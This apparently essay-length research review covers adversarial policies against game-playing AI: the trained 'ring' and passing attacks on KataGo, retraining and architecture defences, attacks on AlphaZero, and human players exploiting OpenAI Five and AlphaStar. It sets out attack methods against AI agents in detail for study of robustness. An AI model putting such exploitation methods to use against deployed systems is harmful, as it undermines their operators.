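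The researchers froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had against the original runner. They also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. Retraining may therefore have removed the weakness that let an opponent win without contact, while leaving the runner open to attacks that use contact.

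Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) strengthened the attack in *Imitating Opponent to Win*. While the adversary was learning, they trained a second network to imitate the victim and used that network's predictions to guide the adversary. On the same robot games, their adversaries avoided defeat more often than those from earlier methods.

### Go and KataGo

The robots were far from expert at their games, so a stronger agent might have resisted such an opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

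In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones do not move once placed. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is *dead* if its owner cannot prevent its capture. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player with more of the board wins, counting both stones and the empty points they surround.

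KataGo's network receives the board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of who will win. KataGo improves on these with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. From a position $x$, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

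Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions examined after move $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability the network assigns to that move, $S$ is the number of positions in a branch, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the search has examined 100 positions beyond $x$. One move has an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 60 positions, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.68. Another has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 9 positions, so it scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.8. The search follows the second move, which scores higher because fewer positions after it have been examined.

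Each position added to the tree counts as a *visit*. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move. During self-play training, the network learns to predict the search's moves and the game's winner.

### Training the attacker

The attacker in this experiment had more access than the one in the robot games. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

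Wang and colleagues call their training method *victim-play*. The adversary plays against the frozen victim and learns only from its own turns, because it is being trained to beat the victim, not to imitate it. The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

The adversary also needed a different kind of search. An ordinary search predicts the opponent's moves using the program's own evaluation of the position, so an adversary using it would never set a trap that it could detect itself. The modified search instead draws the victim's moves from the victim's own network. This predicts a victim perfectly if the victim plays without search, but underestimates one that searches. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by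 the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the first version, with 600 visits per move.

A network with random weights would lose every game to KataGo and have few successes to learn from, so the researchers used a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult opponents. KataGo's developers have published versions of its network from throughout training. The adversary began against an early version and moved to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest version when that version played without search, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

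### Winning by passing

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It claimed one corner and scattered a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended.

The games used the Tromp-Taylor computer rules, under which players don't remove dead stones by agreement. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour, so the scattered stones cost KataGo most of its territory. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted a win by 135 points on average, but one move later it lost by 86.

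Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, and KataGo would have won. Some observers suggested that KataGo passed because it was following human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional features for more human-like play. The network also receives the scoring rules as input, and no other set of rules was more common in its training.

This reply shows that KataGo lost the game it was configured to play. But the attack is weak evidence of how well KataGo handles a fight on the board, and a little search stopped it. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15 percent of games to the standard attack, although the version of the attack that fully modelled KataGo's search still won 88 percent. With 32 visits or more, neither version worked.

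The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had a move outside its own completely secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version. But the rule also created a weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that may not pass can be forced to move first. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, though it could not beat KataGo playing without the rule.

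### Winning by capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the full attack against the version with the passing rule, and the resulting adversary won by capturing stones. Its wins therefore do not depend on how dead stones are scored.

The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before the tenth move. The adversary began its inner group on move 20 and started to enclose the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

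| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Even so, ten million visits is a very large search, taking more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

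KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring-shaped group. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that this happens because the network works out a group's liberties by passing information between neighbouring points, layer by layer. In a ring, the information may travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again and greatly overestimates how safe the group is.

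Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing a single stone so that it broke the ring but barely affected the game. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, and so did the activations of a few groups of units in the 26th layer. Later versions of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions, differed from the earlier one in the same units. These results show that the ring shape itself causes the network to misjudge the position, but they don't confirm that it counts liberties twice.

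More search helped KataGo avoid losing moves in some positions. The team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. However, the adversary had learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more. In games against KataGo with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with six in games with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had played with a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

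### The cost of the attack

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the ring-capturing adversary took 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or about six years, which is 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, with about half as much training, won 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Much of the computation went into running KataGo's search near the end of the curriculum, and the adversary played less than 2 percent as many training games as KataGo had. The passing attack took 20 days, or 0.13 percent of KataGo's computation.

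The expense would deter most people from finding such a weakness, but they could still use one that someone else had found. The team's expert studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public Go server, the expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program there, a customised KataGo. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage could expect to beat anyone.

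Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The human expert also beat Leela Zero, and other players have used the ring attack against at least four programs besides KataGo.

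### Losing to beginners

The adversary itself is a poor Go player. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 playing White. Over more than 2,300 games on the public server, it earned a rating of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It still predicted KataGo's moves in these games, which put it at some disadvantage, but probably not enough to explain such weak play.

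A beginner can therefore beat the adversary, even though the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats any human professional. So the adversary did not win by being better at Go in general.

Some early versions of KataGo resisted attacks that defeated later ones. Partway through its training, the adversary consistently beat the latest network but won less and less often against a much weaker one. When far ahead, the weak network tended to make unnecessary defensive moves, which sometimes happened to save the group under attack.

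### Approximate best responses to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar attack to estimate exploitability. They call the trained attacker an *approximate best response*. Like the adversary of Wang and colleagues, it searches ahead and uses the victim's policy to predict the victim's moves. In poker, it also uses that policy to calculate how likely each possible hand is, given the bets so far.

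Timbers and colleagues trained a Go attacker against each of two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, Go and shogi. One version followed the original design. The other learned its value estimates from positions 25 steps ahead instead of from final results, and it won about 77 percent of games between the two. But it lost about 40 percent of games to its attacker, while the original lost only 20 percent. Choosing between the versions by direct matches alone would therefore have favoured the one that lost more often to its attacker.

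Neither attacker proved that its victim was exploitable, however, because both lost more games than they won. A curriculum that gradually increased the amount of search raised the win rate to around 90 percent. Wang and colleagues break down the published results by the victim's search, giving win rates of 90 percent without search and 65 percent with the usual 800 visits. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with 800 visits. The corresponding figures for KataGo are about 0.95 at 4,096 visits and 0.44 at ten million.

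AlphaZero with 800 visits is also a weaker opponent than KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues could not test it directly because DeepMind has not released it. From three indirect comparisons, they estimated that its strength is between that of the 300 best human players and slightly above that of the best.

Bounds from trained attackers can also be far too low. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that won 1.26 big blinds a hand against a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, the poker program that VRPO later beat narrowly. A simpler method designed for poker, restricted to checking and calling in the first two rounds, had already won about 4.0 big blinds a hand against the original program. So a program can play a close match against another program and still have a very large weakness.

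### A weakness, or just imperfect play?

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so no existing program can play it perfectly, and some opponent must be able to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues accept that finding one proves little by itself. For example, a version of KataGo trained for another year could beat the old one, but this would not be considered an attack.

The adversary that beats KataGo with the ring attack loses to beginners, so it does not win through superior skill. KataGo's mistakes were ones that a beginner could have avoided. Likewise, the robot runner had no trouble with its adversary once the adversary was masked from its view, so the correct response was well within its ability.

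The strongest reason for caution is that such a weakness may rarely matter. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for years without apparently exploiting either weakness. Rings are rare in normal games, so its failure to handle them hardly affected its results. A determined opponent with a copy of the program can find such an attack, but KataGo is still as strong against people who don't know the trick. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

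KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, so these win rates apply to the version that Wang and colleagues attacked, not to every later one.

### What carries over to agents that learn from pixels

None of these victims was a deep Q-network, and none learned from pixels. The robots received joint positions. KataGo and AlphaZero received the exact board position, and KataGo also received hand-designed features, such as the number of liberties each group has. KataGo learns from its own search and the results of games rather than by Q-learning. The win rates therefore cannot be used to predict how often a trained opponent would beat an Atari agent.

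An attacker can train an opponent against any frozen policy without knowing how the policy learned or what it receives as input. Whether the attack would succeed depends on the agent and the game.

There are good reasons to expect that it often would. KataGo failed even though it received the exact position of every stone, so exact information does not prevent this kind of mistake. Learning from pixels adds more ways to misread a situation. The robots and KataGo also trained through self-play, against opponents that kept changing, whereas a standard Pong agent trains against only one built-in program.

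In the HackAtari tests, DQN and PPO lost badly at Pong when the opposing paddle stood still after each shot, which the rules of two-player Pong allow. The researchers found this weakness by hand, so an attacker trained against the same frozen agents would probably find it too, and perhaps worse ones.

A Pong opponent, however, controls only one paddle and, through it, the ball, which is much less than a humanoid robot controls in sumo. This should make the attack harder if the comparison between humanoids and ants reflects a general rule. The ring weakness depends on shapes that occur in Go and has no obvious counterpart in Pong. Single-player games such as Breakout have no opponent to train, so an attacker would have to alter the game or the agent's observations instead.

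## Experiments on defending against retrained opponents

A defender can train against a known attack, so beating that attack proves little. One simulated runner learned to cope with a blocker lying on the ground, but then lost to a new blocker that tripped it. A defence is convincing only if it withstands an *adaptive attack*, in which a new adversary trains against the defended agent.

The most thorough tests of this kind are in Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences against the ring attack that Wang and colleagues had used on KataGo, and trained new adversaries against each. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the best programs play far better than any human, the opponent can only make legal moves, and playing well in a zero-sum game does not fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit. The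 ring attack is also simple enough that beginners can learn to stop it.

### Three measures of robustness

Since every existing Go program is exploitable to some degree, Tseng and colleagues use three narrower definitions of robustness.

*Human robustness* concerns blunders that a person would have avoided. The definition uses an imaginary, all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the person, without hindsight, would never consistently and intentionally do much better. The observer chooses when to hand over a decision, so the person does not have to predict when the program will fail. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky accidents, such as a beginner who wastes moves capturing dead stones and happens to remove stones the adversary needed.

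*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation that can produce a successful adversary. For a victim $\pi$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\big\{\text{training cost of } \pi_{\text{adv}} : \pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\big\}$$

The adversary is allowed no more computation per move than the victim. The training computation it needs to win with probability $p = 0.5$ cannot exceed the amount used to train the victim, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent. Experiments can only give upper limits on the computation needed, since an attack that requires less may exist.

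*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's win rate against the adversary rises as the victim searches more before each move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, more search is a poor defense.

### Training on hand-made positions

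In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 percent of self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. They added more positions as online players found new configurations, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. The defence worked against the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues retrained that adversary against a network from May 2023, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits per move.

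Tseng and colleagues tested the strongest network from December 2023, which had received a full year of this training and never lost to the original adversary. Retraining raised the adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 percent, using 8 percent as much computation as the defence. The new adversary still captured rings, but it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect the defence had left fewer working versions of the attack. More search by the victim reduced the adversary's win rate to 65 percent at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536.

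The researchers trained another adversary from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered rings. It found a "gift" attack that won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves this rule makes illegal, and the gift would not have benefited KataGo even without the rule. The attack's win rate dropped sharply above 1,024 visits.

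In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the ring attack that had won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits won only 3 percent, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, which learned to build larger, longer rings. It won 75 percent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. Its last stage of training took 293 GPU-days, measured as days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's training had used about 8,000 GPU-days between the December and May networks, although nearly all of that went into ordinary play.

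### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions depend on someone noticing each new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the undefended KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each round they did the following:

1. They trained the victim until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. The adversary was its opponent in 18 percent of games, and the rest were self-play.
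2. They froze the victim and trained the adversary further against it.

The self-play games preserved the victim's general skill. In preliminary tests, the network often became much weaker when self-play supplied 80 percent of the training data or less, and it learned to resist the adversary more slowly when self-play supplied 95 percent or more. With the chosen mixture of games, self-play supplied about 90 percent of the data, because the victim learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary.

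With 256 visits, each new victim soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games, but rarely in 100 percent, even though the adversary was a weak player. With a little search, each victim could also generally beat all the earlier adversaries, so the process was not simply repeating itself. But the last adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59 percent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

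The adversaries could also still beat earlier victims, even though their training data no longer included games from previous rounds. The victims' data still included every earlier attack. The adversaries' skills therefore transferred to other victims more readily than the victims' defenses transferred to new attacks. The last adversary won 36 percent of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against.

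All the adversaries in this series captured rings. They differed mainly in where the ring was and what was inside it. Some placed a large group inside, others a tiny one. A person who could stop one version could almost certainly stop them all, but the victims had to learn to stop each one separately.

Tseng and colleagues tested the final victim against an attacker from outside the series by retraining the early adversary against that victim alone. The adversary learned to make the victim build a ring containing *bamboo joints*, which are two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. These are normally strong connections, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the player can connect at the other. The adversary threatens to split a joint, the victim defends it, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have prevented this by capturing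 one of several stones the adversary had left exposed.

This attack won 81 percent of games when the victim used 512 visits but 4 percent when it used 4,096. Another new adversary, trained from the original ring attacker, won 91 percent and 5 percent at the same settings. Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than the victim's 512, but the extra visits were not the main reason they won. With only 64 visits, they and the gift adversary still won between 55 and 91 percent of games against their victims.

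The fall from 81 to 4 percent is a real gain, since the original ring attack had quickly become effective against victims that searched more. But the last adversary in the series still won more than half its games against the victim at 4,096 visits. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because training progress is hard to predict. The original ring adversary had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

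The table shows how often each adversary won, by the victim's visits per move. The last column gives the total computation used to produce each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to produce its victim.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attack compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | – | 97% | – | 10% |
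| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |

None of the defended programs met the standard of human robustness, because an amateur could have avoided the losing moves in all these attacks. They were fairly robust by the inference-compute standard against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks, but not against the strongest ring attacks.

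### Changing the network

KataGo's network is mostly convolutional, and each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains that he also gave the network a way to gather information from the whole board within a single layer. Even so, Wu suggested that the ring weakness arose because the network counts liberties locally. A *vision transformer* divides the board into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer. If local processing caused the weakness, a transformer might not share it.

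Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer through self-play, using none of KataGo's games. They estimate that it played as well as the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original ring adversary, which loses to human beginners and had never been trained against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. Relative to the victim's training, this is much more compute than the KataGo attacks used, mainly because the transformer had received little training.

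Both the transformer and a small convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. The transformer's 16 layers might have been too few to analyse a large ring, but this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the transformer also misjudged rings on small boards. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but after 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent.

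A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has produced a more encouraging result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained this network and a purely convolutional one on a million games between strong human players, then made both play the original ring adversary from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4 percent of games and the mixed network in 23.9 percent. The mixed network also did better in ordinary play, winning 60.9 percent of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6 percent for the convolutional network.

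However, the adversary had trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not retrain it against either of their networks. KataGo's December 2023 network had done even better against the original adversary, losing no games, but it lost most of its games to the retrained adversary. The mixed network may well evaluate rings better, but the experiment does not show how well it would resist an adversary that adapts.

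### Why new rings keep working

Since a transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that always plays an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way has little incentive to explore unusual positions. It can learn a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails on rings.

The results of Ju and colleagues complicate this explanation, because their convolutional network learned from human games rather than self-play and still lost most of its games from ring positions. Rings are also rare in human games, so a lack of varied examples could explain both failures.

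One contributor to *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong discussion, estimated that a simple way of counting liberties that ignores rings would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so a network would gain little in training from learning a more complicated method. Tseng and colleagues attribute the comment to KataGo's developer.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives another example of a rule that fails on rings. An *eye* is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes cannot be captured. Players usually judge an eye false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, but a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that look false. People usually understand the exception after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of many combinations.

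According to Wu, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because whether a ring can be captured can depend on many interacting details, such as the liberties and eyes of several groups. This fits the experiments, in which new adversaries kept finding versions of the ring that the training examples had not covered.

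### Training against more varied opponents

If a lack of variety is the cause, an obvious remedy is to train against a wider range of opponents. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a *league* with three kinds of player. The *main agents* played against current and past members of the league, *main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents, and *league exploiters* searched for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Exploiters did not have to play well in general, and DeepMind reset them periodically so that they would look for new weaknesses. Retrained attackers were thus a regular part of training, much like in the nine rounds in Go, but with several attackers at once.

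Tseng and colleagues regard such populations as promising but did not test one in Go. In 2022, Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave had trained victims against populations of different sizes in two games, then trained new adversaries against those victims. Victims trained against larger populations took longer to exploit. This is direct evidence that variety helps against new attackers, though the games were far simpler than Go.

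Pinto and colleagues also tested Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, the 2017 method in which a second network disturbs the agent's movements during training, against new adversaries. They froze the trained agents and trained the new adversaries to push them off balance. In simulated tasks such as walking and hopping, these agents did better than agents trained without an adversary, and they also coped better with changes in mass and friction. However, the new adversaries could apply only the same kinds of force as those in training, so the result shows robustness to familiar kinds of disturbance but not to an opponent free to invent a strategy.

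PATROL (2023) is a training method for two-player competitive games that treats robust training as a search for an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues, who developed it, proved a lower bound on the trained agent's performance against any opponent. The bound depends on training getting close enough to an equilibrium. Researchers cannot check this exactly in a game as large as Go, so they still need to test agents against new attacks.

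### Letting the agent keep learning

All these defences produce an agent that has stopped learning by the time it faces the attacker. An agent that kept learning could adapt after the first few losses, and the attacker would no longer have an exact copy to practise on. Tseng and colleagues suggested this defence but did not test it.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues studied a form of this kind of defence in 2018, using simulated robots that wrestled the same opponent over several rounds. They used *meta-learning*, which trains a network to improve quickly with a few further updates. Robots trained this way adapted more successfully between rounds than those that relied on ordinary further training or on memory, even when the opponent was also improving. But the opponents were improving at wrestling in general, not searching for ways to exploit how the robots learned, such as by losing on purpose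 to teach them a bad habit.

KataGo's training history is a slow test of continual learning. Its developers released new networks throughout 2023, and the retrained ring adversary continued to beat them, including networks newer than any it had trained against. Ordinary further training did not remove the weakness. The adversary's win rate fell substantially only after the developers added positions from its games to KataGo's training data. This defense worked faster than it had against the original ring attack.

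### The cost of defending

Repairing a known weakness took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds in Go, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim needed only 8 GPU-days to learn to resist the previous adversary, while training the next adversary took 1,195. The attacker still has an advantage, because it needs only one weakness and the defender has to fix them all. A defender using this method also has to supply the compute for the attacks it trains on. Tseng and colleagues therefore see generating attacks with less compute as one of the main routes to a robust program.

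| Defence | Main cost | Ordinary play | Result against a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | Finding attacks; under 1% of self-play games | KataGo continued to improve | Lost 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds | 282 GPU-days for victims, 5,114 for adversaries | Slightly weaker | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 563 GPU-days, from scratch | Weaker for the same computation | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |
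| Mixed network | New network; about 50% slower per position on a small board | Stronger | Not tested |

After the nine rounds, the victim lost 66 percent of its games to the original KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits, though it still played well above human level. Training on hand-made positions did not obviously weaken play, but these positions made up a much smaller part of training. The percentages in the last column cannot be used to rank the defences because they come from different attackers with different amounts of training.

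These win rates are for networks from May 2024 or earlier. KataGo's training site lists several stronger networks since then, including a large one that joined its self-play training in April 2026. KataGo's release notes for May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), mention experimental support for training transformers. Later, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reported in *Transformers are here* that KataGo had released a transformer network that was significantly stronger and made fewer mistakes in complicated fights. AI Sensei gives no results against ring attacks, and the vision transformer of Tseng and colleagues was also vulnerable to them, so the new design alone is no reason to assume that KataGo is now safe from them.

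## Matches against human players who adapt

Matches against people show how programs fare against opponents who can change their plan after a loss, but they are not controlled experiments. The players get few games, developers often change the program between events, and the result may depend on time limits or reaction speed as well as strategy. Matches are most informative when the same people play an unchanged program many times.

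### OpenAI Five's public games

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy a structure in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program trained to play a version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It learned with PPO, playing 80 percent of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. At each step it received about 16,000 values from the game, such as the health and position of each unit, rather than the screen image.

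In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, two games to nil. A few days later OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. The company wanted to know whether people could reliably beat it, since clever strategies had worked against an earlier program for one-on-one games (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI Five had lost a game the previous August when, according to OpenAI (2018), the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it.

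In the public event, 3,193 human teams played 7,257 games and won 42, or 0.6 percent. The total includes 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins for its program. The human teams won 1.0 percent of the games they finished.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that OpenAI had switched off learning, so every team faced the same policy and could repeat whatever had worked. The 42 wins went to 29 teams, and GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that one team won ten times. The other 28 teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. But these counts may miss some repeat winners, because some people probably won with more than one team. GamesBeat reports that 115 people beat the program, while 29 teams of five would have 145 places.

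According to WIN.gg, the longest winning streak was ten games. Teams that won at least once won 24 percent of their games, and a team with that chance in each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts. The streak is therefore hard to put down to luck, and the team had probably found an approach it could repeat. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. A repeatable approach could still have been difficult, since most of the winners were very highly ranked players.

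There is less evidence that the knowledge spread. Players worked together to catalogue weaknesses, but the rate at which new teams won hardly changed. Three teams won in the first 1,000 games, and another 26 won in the remaining 6,257, or about four per 1,000. Four days may not have been long enough for most teams to learn a difficult strategy.

### AlphaStar's exhibition loss

In December 2018 AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind trained in a league, beat two professional players 5–0 each. The second was Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that the professionals faced a different agent in every game. A weakness a player found in one game might therefore be missing from the next opponent.

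In January 2019 MaNa played one more game, against a new version of AlphaStar, in front of a live audience. He harassed it with a flying transport called a warp prism, and won. In the online discussion *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one contributor said the problem was that AlphaStar responded to the transport in the same way each time. Once MaNa recognised the pattern, he could repeat the tactic within the same game.

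The new version had to move a camera around the map and saw about one screen at a time, whereas the agents that had beaten MaNa could see everything visible to their units at once. It had also trained for only seven days, about half as long as they had. Korzekwa thinks these two handicaps were the main reasons it lost, but does not rule out that the earlier agents had the same weakness and MaNa needed six games to find it.

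DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives some reason to doubt that the camera restriction explains much of the loss to MaNa. In DeepMind's internal ratings, the version with the restriction was almost as strong as one without it, and both were rated above MaNa. However, those ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, which may never have tried MaNa's tactic.

AlphaStar's ten earlier wins are also hard to interpret, because it could act faster than a person at decisive moments. Korzekwa found 14 times when it averaged more than 400 actions a minute over five seconds of combat, but no clear case of a professional doing so. DeepMind instead attributed the wins to better decisions.

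Later in 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft's European ranking system, with tighter limits on its speed. It reached the level of the top 200 players in the region, but players who studied recordings of its games saw it block itself into its own base and persist with failing strategies. Anonymity made the test fairer in one respect, since people played normally, but it also kept most of them from adapting to AlphaStar in particular. The results are therefore better evidence of its general skill than of its exploitability.

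### Ace, a robot that changed between matches

Ace is a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, which described it in *Nature* in April 2026. Engineers designed its perception system separately from the policy that controls its strokes. Nine ordinary cameras track the ball, and three event-based sensors, which register only changes in brightness, measure its spin. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the whole system reacts in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite players.

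A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning in simulation controls the robot's strokes, turning sensor information into movements of its eight joints. During training, the critic received perfect information about the simulated ball, while the policy received only realistic sensor readings. Serves came from a separate search through possible motions. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that reinforcement learning contributed mostly to the skill of hitting the ball, and that tactics and strategy still have room for improvement.

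Ace is also designed to vary its shots. According to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, a higher-level program picks a skill for each shot and the policy carries it out. This makes Ace harder to predict, although picking skills for variety is not the same as calculating the mixture that an opponent can exploit least.

In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, meaning people with more than ten years' experience who trained for about 20 hours a week. It lost both its matches against professionals, though it won one game, as Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, reports. By the following spring it was beating professionals regularly. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives these results for best-of-three matches:

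| Opponent | Date in 2026 | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 17 February | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | 26 February | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| Ono | 4 March | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| Shiomi | 18 March | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| Okano | 18 March | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Kihara | 25 March | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 25 March | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
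| Igarashi | 25 March | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | 21 April | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

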